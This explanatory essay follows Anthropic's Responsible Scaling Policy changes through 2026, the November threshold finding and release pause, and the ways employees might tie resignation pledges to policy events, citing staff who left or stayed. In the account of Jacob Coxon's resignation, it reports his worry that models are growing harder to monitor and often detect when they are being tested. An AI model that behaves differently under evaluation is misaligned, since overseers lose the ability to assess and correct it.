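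Habryka also pointed to a public exchange from 2023 in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After Version 3.0, Hubinger said that he had been defending the clarity of the text and had not claimed that it would never change. That is a fair reading of his reply, but someone deciding in 2023 whether to trust the company would probably also have taken it to mean that the conditions would stay in place.

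Habryka's account of private conversations is hard to check, and Karnofsky was surprised that people had offered so few specific examples of promises they had relied on. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supported the general point. Thomas thought the 2023 exchange was a poor example but wrote that the company's tone and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments". Thomas called this poor judgement, admitted contributing to it, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment.

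Thomas also said that early discussion of something like Version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Some employees could therefore see, more than a year before the public found out, that the promise might be dropped.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it.

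Mowshowitz rejected the defence that the promise had always been conditional. The 2024 exception applied only when a careless rival was at or near a threshold, but Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross one first. He feared that "you should see one of the other guys" would become an excuse for almost any risk, and wanted Anthropic to say it was "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them.

The cases for calling Version 3.0 a breach and for calling it an amendment are both sound because they concern different acts. The board changed the text as the policy allowed, but employees had earlier led people to expect more than the text could guarantee.

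### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the details:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** revised the AI research threshold. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside Appendix A, which is a statement of attitude more than a duty.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** strengthened oversight by giving the Trust its powers over external review and a right to regular briefings.
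- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model must now be able to replace scarce world-leading experts, where before it had only to help a team significantly. But the weapons in question need only threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, where before the harm had to be far greater. The change is therefore mixed.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It also narrowed access inside the company. Anthropic had promised fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises them to at least 200 employees. The rest get a version with minimal redactions.

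Version 3.4 also clarified that Anthropic will not count the AI research threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays steady or slows for other reasons.

### The AI research threshold in November

In October 2026, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its stated concern for safety, including the removal of the unilateral commitments in Version 3.0. In a long reply, as summarized by Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items better, including the "second place" comment. He also listed costly choices Anthropic had made, such as supporting California's AI safety law, delaying the Mythos model and filtering biological content strictly. These choices show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money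 for safety, but they do not address the complaint that it withdrew a promise.

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock market filing that it might "imminently" meet the new policy's AI research threshold, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. It added that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy.

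METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment, followed three days later. METR had seen a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

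On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment saying that it had now met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the company's document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the amendment's finding on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and Version 3.4 counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

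Under Version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, stronger red-teaming and externally reviewed Risk Reports, but does not by itself require a pause. Version 2.2 was much stricter about a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4 security for it and had to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. The November finding concerned expected models, so the old rule might not have applied immediately, but Anthropic would have had to prepare for it.

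### What the pause of 30 November covers

On 30 November, Anthropic announced two delays. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

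As described, the release pause does not cover models already on sale. A pause on general release would still allow internal use and limited access for selected customers. Internal use matters because the danger behind the AI research threshold comes largely from models working inside the company. The training delay addresses that danger more directly because it postpones the next model altogether.

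Amodei described Anthropic's actions as "voluntary and unilateral", and Version 3.4 supports this. The expected models could well satisfy the first condition in Appendix A, but Anthropic would have a duty to delay only if there were also clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every close competitor could make a strong safety case. The pause fits the sentence added in Version 3.1 about considering a pause in other cases. Because it is voluntary, Anthropic can end it without amending the policy.

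In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down and proposed laws to control the pace. His company had now slowed down on its own, which weakens the claim that it cannot risk acting before its rivals. But a six-week delay is little evidence of whether it could risk one of several years.

In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Six weeks is a short time, and investors did not seem to expect a heavy cost. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

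## Choosing what a resignation pledge should be tied to

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, has given the fullest public example of an employee's personal red lines. He wrote some of them down before he joined and added others as new subjects came up, including the RSP and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He preferred not to publish the whole list, but said he would quit if:

- he thought Anthropic was, on balance, bad for the world
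- the company abolished the Trust without a good replacement
- it severely or willfully violated the RSP, or misled the public about it
- he lost trust in the integrity of its leadership

Some of his lines are "hard", meaning that a particular event decides whether they have been crossed. Others are "soft" and depend on his judgement at the time. In making that judgement, he will not count certain things, such as his pay or the donations he has pledged, as reasons to stay or keep quiet.

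Hatfield-Dodds's red line would never apply if the Trust slowly lost its influence without being abolished. A commenter asked what he would do if the Trust survived but provided no meaningful oversight, which the commenter thought was already the case. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the trustees' right to appoint most of the board was real control, and that they saw the company's safety reports before it released a model. The commenter accepted that the trustees formally had this power but doubted that they used it much.

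### Whether Version 3.0 crossed his line

After Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, another commenter asked Hatfield-Dodds why he did not consider Version 3.0 a willful violation. The commenter thought the amendment procedure meant little if the company was always likely to change the policy once it became too burdensome, and asked what would count as a violation without simply amounting to distrust of the leadership.

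Hatfield-Dodds answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He gave five examples of serious or willful violations:

- Anthropic goes ahead because rivals already pose the risk, without the approval of the board and the Trust.
- It breaks the promises in Appendix A about delaying when it is in the lead.
- It knowingly puts misleading content in a Risk Report.
- It redacts too much from the reports it gives to external reviewers.
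- It retaliates against someone who reports noncompliance.

He also denied that cost was the reason for the rewrite. He thought following the old version would not have led to good outcomes, partly because governments had done less than he had hoped and several competitors had promised very little. He might still quit over a revision he considered bad, under his lines about harm to the world or trust in the leadership. He therefore uses the policy to identify breaches, but relies on his own judgement to decide whether an amendment is bad.

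Another objection concerned the words "or misleading the public about it". The objector guessed that most people had understood the old promise as "we won't do this", with no exception for publicly changing course first. The objector argued that Anthropic could easily have corrected them, and that if it let a convenient misunderstanding stand, Hatfield-Dodds's condition was met even though the amendment itself followed the rules.

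This objection is stronger than the one about procedure, because Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. But Hatfield-Dodds's wording leaves unclear whether silence counts as misleading. Another commenter asked whether "severe or willful" applied to misleading the public as well as to violating the policy. If it does, an honest failure to correct people might count only if it was severe, while a small but deliberate deception would count. Anyone copying this red line should decide both points in advance.

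### Five possible triggers

The table applies five possible triggers to past events, for an employee who joined before October 2024. "Yes" means the employee would have had to resign. The results are the author's analysis of the public record.

| Trigger | Late evaluations, 2024 | Version 2.0 | Lapsed ASL-4 promise | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the current text | Yes | No | No | No | No |
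| Any softening since joining | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undisclosed change | No | Yes | Partly | Borderline | Borderline |
| Bypassed board or Trust | No | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Overall judgement | Unlikely | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

The breach test is too sensitive to small lapses and doesn't catch major weakening of the policy. Adding "severe or willful", as Hatfield-Dodds does, solves only the first problem.

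The softening test has the opposite fault, since it would have required the employee to leave over Version 2.0's longer testing interval alone. Its result also depends on when someone was hired. A person who joined in March 2026 would compare later texts with Version 3.0, so a promise dropped before then would not count. The advantage of a fixed starting point is that it catches small changes that add up. Anthropic took two stages to withdraw its promise to define ASL-4, and an employee who compared each version only with the one before might have accepted both.

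A narrower pledge would be tied to a single promise. For example, an employee could have pledged to leave if Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind. The changes to the testing interval and the insider rules would not have triggered this pledge, but Version 3.0 would have. But the employee would have had to choose the right promise beforehand and decide whether a new exception counted as removal.

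The disclosure test lets the company change its commitments openly, but the outcome depends on where the company must disclose the change. For example, the end of the ASL-4 promise appears in the change log but not on the update page. If the employee requires the log to name every dropped commitment, the ASL-4 change in Version 2.1 and the insider change in Version 2.2 pass, while Versions 2.0 and 3.0 fail. That result is fairly sensible, but the test would also require someone to resign over poor record-keeping.

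No public evidence shows that Anthropic bypassed the board or the Trust in any of these cases. The closest case was the company's disputed failure to update the policy when it replaced its autonomy tests. This trigger concerns only whether the process was followed, so a board that willingly approves a bad policy does not set it off. Most employees may also be unable to tell whether the company properly consulted the trustees.

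Overall judgement is the only trigger that can cover everything, including dangers the policy never mentions. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, relied mainly on it. Before starting, Carlsmith wrote of hoping to admit it and leave if the job turned out to be a mistake. Carlsmith also named a more definite condition, saying that losing the freedom to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. The weakness of overall judgement is that the person making it may change along with the company.

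### Why decide in advance

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic's leadership, asked its employees whether they could "pre-register what kind of evidence would cause you to leave". Samin also asked whether the leaders would ever be unable to justify dropping a promise they badly needed to drop. An employee who waits for the justification will hear it from people they like and trust, at a time when leaving would be most disruptive. An employee who has already written down what would make them leave will at least notice if their standard has changed.

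Carlsmith recognised this danger and planned to keep in touch with people outside the company who held different views. But Carlsmith did not want to promise never to move closer to colleagues' views, since some of those views might be right. A pledge tied to a written line can hold someone to an old mistake as well as to a principle. One compromise is to allow changes to the line but require a written reason for each, ideally shown to someone outside the company.

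Money is another reason to decide early. Carlsmith planned to accept equity for the time being, but acknowledged that staff who hold it may lose money when they put safety first. Carlsmith gave weight to the good that donations could do and to personal security and family, and intended to stay financially comfortable with leaving or with the shares losing value. A commenter thought that people who assess dangerous models should not stand to lose huge sums if they recommend stopping. An Anthropic employee replied that equity had almost no effect on their own decisions and that social pressure was a larger source of bias. Others pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them.

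Unvested shares, which an employee does not yet own outright, make leaving expensive. People who leave normally keep their vested shares, which gives them a reason not to say anything that lowers the company's value. Giving shares to charity does not fully solve this. According to one employee, Anthropic matches donations by relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity. If such a person holds $1 million in shares and pledges half, charities could receive a total of $2 million. If the shares then lost half their value, the charities would lose $1 million and the employee would lose $250,000 on the shares they kept. Hatfield-Dodds's rule against counting either pay or pledged donations covers both losses.

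Staff can also use a pledge to warn the company. Leaders who know that 50 researchers will leave if they remove a safeguard can consider that before they decide, but they can't consider a red line that staff keep private. Hatfield-Dodds's partial list is a middle course, because leaders know some of what would make him resign but cannot plan around the rest.

### What a pledge can cost

Someone who resigns loses most of their influence inside the company. If the people who care most about a safeguard are the first to leave when the company weakens it, people who care less will make the next decision. Hatfield-Dodds said he would read concrete suggestions for improving the current policy and argue internally for the ones he agreed with, which he could not do after quitting. This drawback is greatest for a pledge tied to any softening of the policy, because people would resign over changes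 they might have been able to reverse.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much influence an employee would give up by resigning. Employees can also use that influence as an excuse to stay indefinitely, since they can nearly always hope to have more effect next time. And an employee who threatens to leave if the company crosses a certain line, but stays after it does, will find it harder to convince anyone that they would leave over the next one.

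Another objection is that public pledges would become empty. The blogger lovkush suggested public red lines to an Anthropic researcher at a party, and the researcher predicted that they would become a checkbox exercise, with people copying a standard statement that had no consequences. This is one conversation, which lovkush admits to remembering poorly, but the worry is reasonable. "I will leave if Anthropic becomes reckless" is easy to sign without meaning it, because the signer decides what reckless means. That is harder to do with a dated pledge that names an event and a deadline for leaving.

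Pledges could also encourage the company to promise less. If staff pledge to resign over breaches, managers have a reason to amend the policy before doing what it forbids. A pledge to resign over softenings gives managers a reason to avoid ambitious commitments, because they couldn't withdraw one later without losing staff. They might also word new commitments so vaguely that nobody could show they had been weakened. Tying the pledge to disclosure creates less of this pressure because the company can still lower a promise if it says so plainly.

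A company's incentive to get around a pledge is probably weak when few people have signed it. The incentive grows with the number of signatories, as does the pledge's effectiveness. One proposal for a joint pledge predicts that a company that cared little about safety would look for ways to proceed without technically crossing the agreed lines.

### Steps short of resigning alone

An employee who suspects a breach can first report it. Anthropic has a policy on reporting noncompliance with the RSP and preventing retaliation. It released an updated version internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added reporting channels and a way for staff to make informal inquiries about possible violations. These options suit a case like the late evaluations, where an employee may want an explanation and a correction much more than they want to leave. A pledge could then apply only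 if the company ignored a serious report or punished the person who made it.

Reporting has the same limit as the breach test, because a properly approved change that weakens the Responsible Scaling Policy is not noncompliance. Staff can still object to the change, but the reporting policy gives them no obvious grounds for doing so.

lovkush proposed a regular review instead. Every six months, an employee would state publicly that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their work and had decided to stay or leave. People could copy this statement too, but lovkush thought most would not post it without having reflected, whereas they might sincerely list red lines and later change their minds. In the conversation with the researcher, the idea became a private talk every six months. The researcher first feared an inquisition by safety advocates but, in lovkush's telling, ran out of good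 reasons to refuse.

A review lets a person consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing a pledge. It protects less well against gradual drift, because the person can decide to stay each time. Rereading the earlier answers before writing the next one would help.

Under both of these, the employee acts alone. A conditional collective pledge takes effect only if enough others join. In one proposal, researchers at the leading AI companies would agree to stop work on making models more capable for a set number of months once enough of their peers had signed. They could take leave or work only on safety instead of resigning. If the threshold were 500, no one would have to stop until the 500th person signed.

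The organisers would first survey researchers on what they might accept. They would then publish the number of signatories at each company without naming the company. Even a pledge that never took effect would therefore show how many people were willing to make a sacrifice. The proposer took inspiration from biologists who voluntarily gave up work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because of its possible dangers.

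Organisers of a pledge must check that signatories work at these companies without exposing them to their employers, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Foreign staff in the United States may have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor if they lose their jobs. One commenter said that weaker companies were only a few months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would require researchers at those companies to take part too.

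Another proposal asks staff to agree to resign together if their company crosses shared red lines. A third party would keep the names confidential and tell the employer how many people had signed. It might also decide whether the company had crossed a line, though this could still be hard to judge. The signatories would need identical wording, since an employer can more easily discount hundreds of slightly different promises. "Any softening since I joined" would be a poor collective trigger because colleagues hired in different years would have different lines. Tying the pledge to a named promise or an agreed disclosure rule would work better.

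### Who left, who stayed and why

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He said staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

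Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development.

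Coxon's reasons fit the overall-judgement trigger. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and often detected when researchers were testing them. None of these reported reasons involved a breach or revision of the RSP, so a pledge tied only to the policy would not have required him to leave.

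Evan Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In the reply quoted by Stanciuc, he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than humans acts as people intend). He added that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

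Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, also recommended Coxon's posts, writing in a personal capacity. Marks said developers carried on because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win. Researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, Marks said, but had no method that could reliably align them. Many staff desperately wanted to slow down, according to Marks, who had signed an open letter to that effect. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed that July letter.

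Marks stayed at Anthropic hoping that safety research there would make extinction less likely. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks broadly agreed about the danger, so a red line such as "I will leave if I think AI could kill everyone" would not explain why they chose differently. They differed more over what a person could achieve by staying. An employee who relies on overall judgement should therefore write down what they expect their work to accomplish, and by when, as well as how much risk they will accept.

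An earlier departure may have had a closer connection to the policy. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, 15 days before Version 3.0 took effect. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*, his letter described pressure within the organisation to set aside what mattered most, but cited no specific incident or decision. NDTV called his post "rather cryptic" and reported that some commentators suspected a compromise on AI safety.

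A later account, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, linked Sharma's departure at least partly to Anthropic's decision to change its safety policy. The timing makes this possible, since many employees could follow the early discussion of the rewrite. But his public explanation did not name the policy. He also wrote about crises well beyond AI and planned to study poetry.
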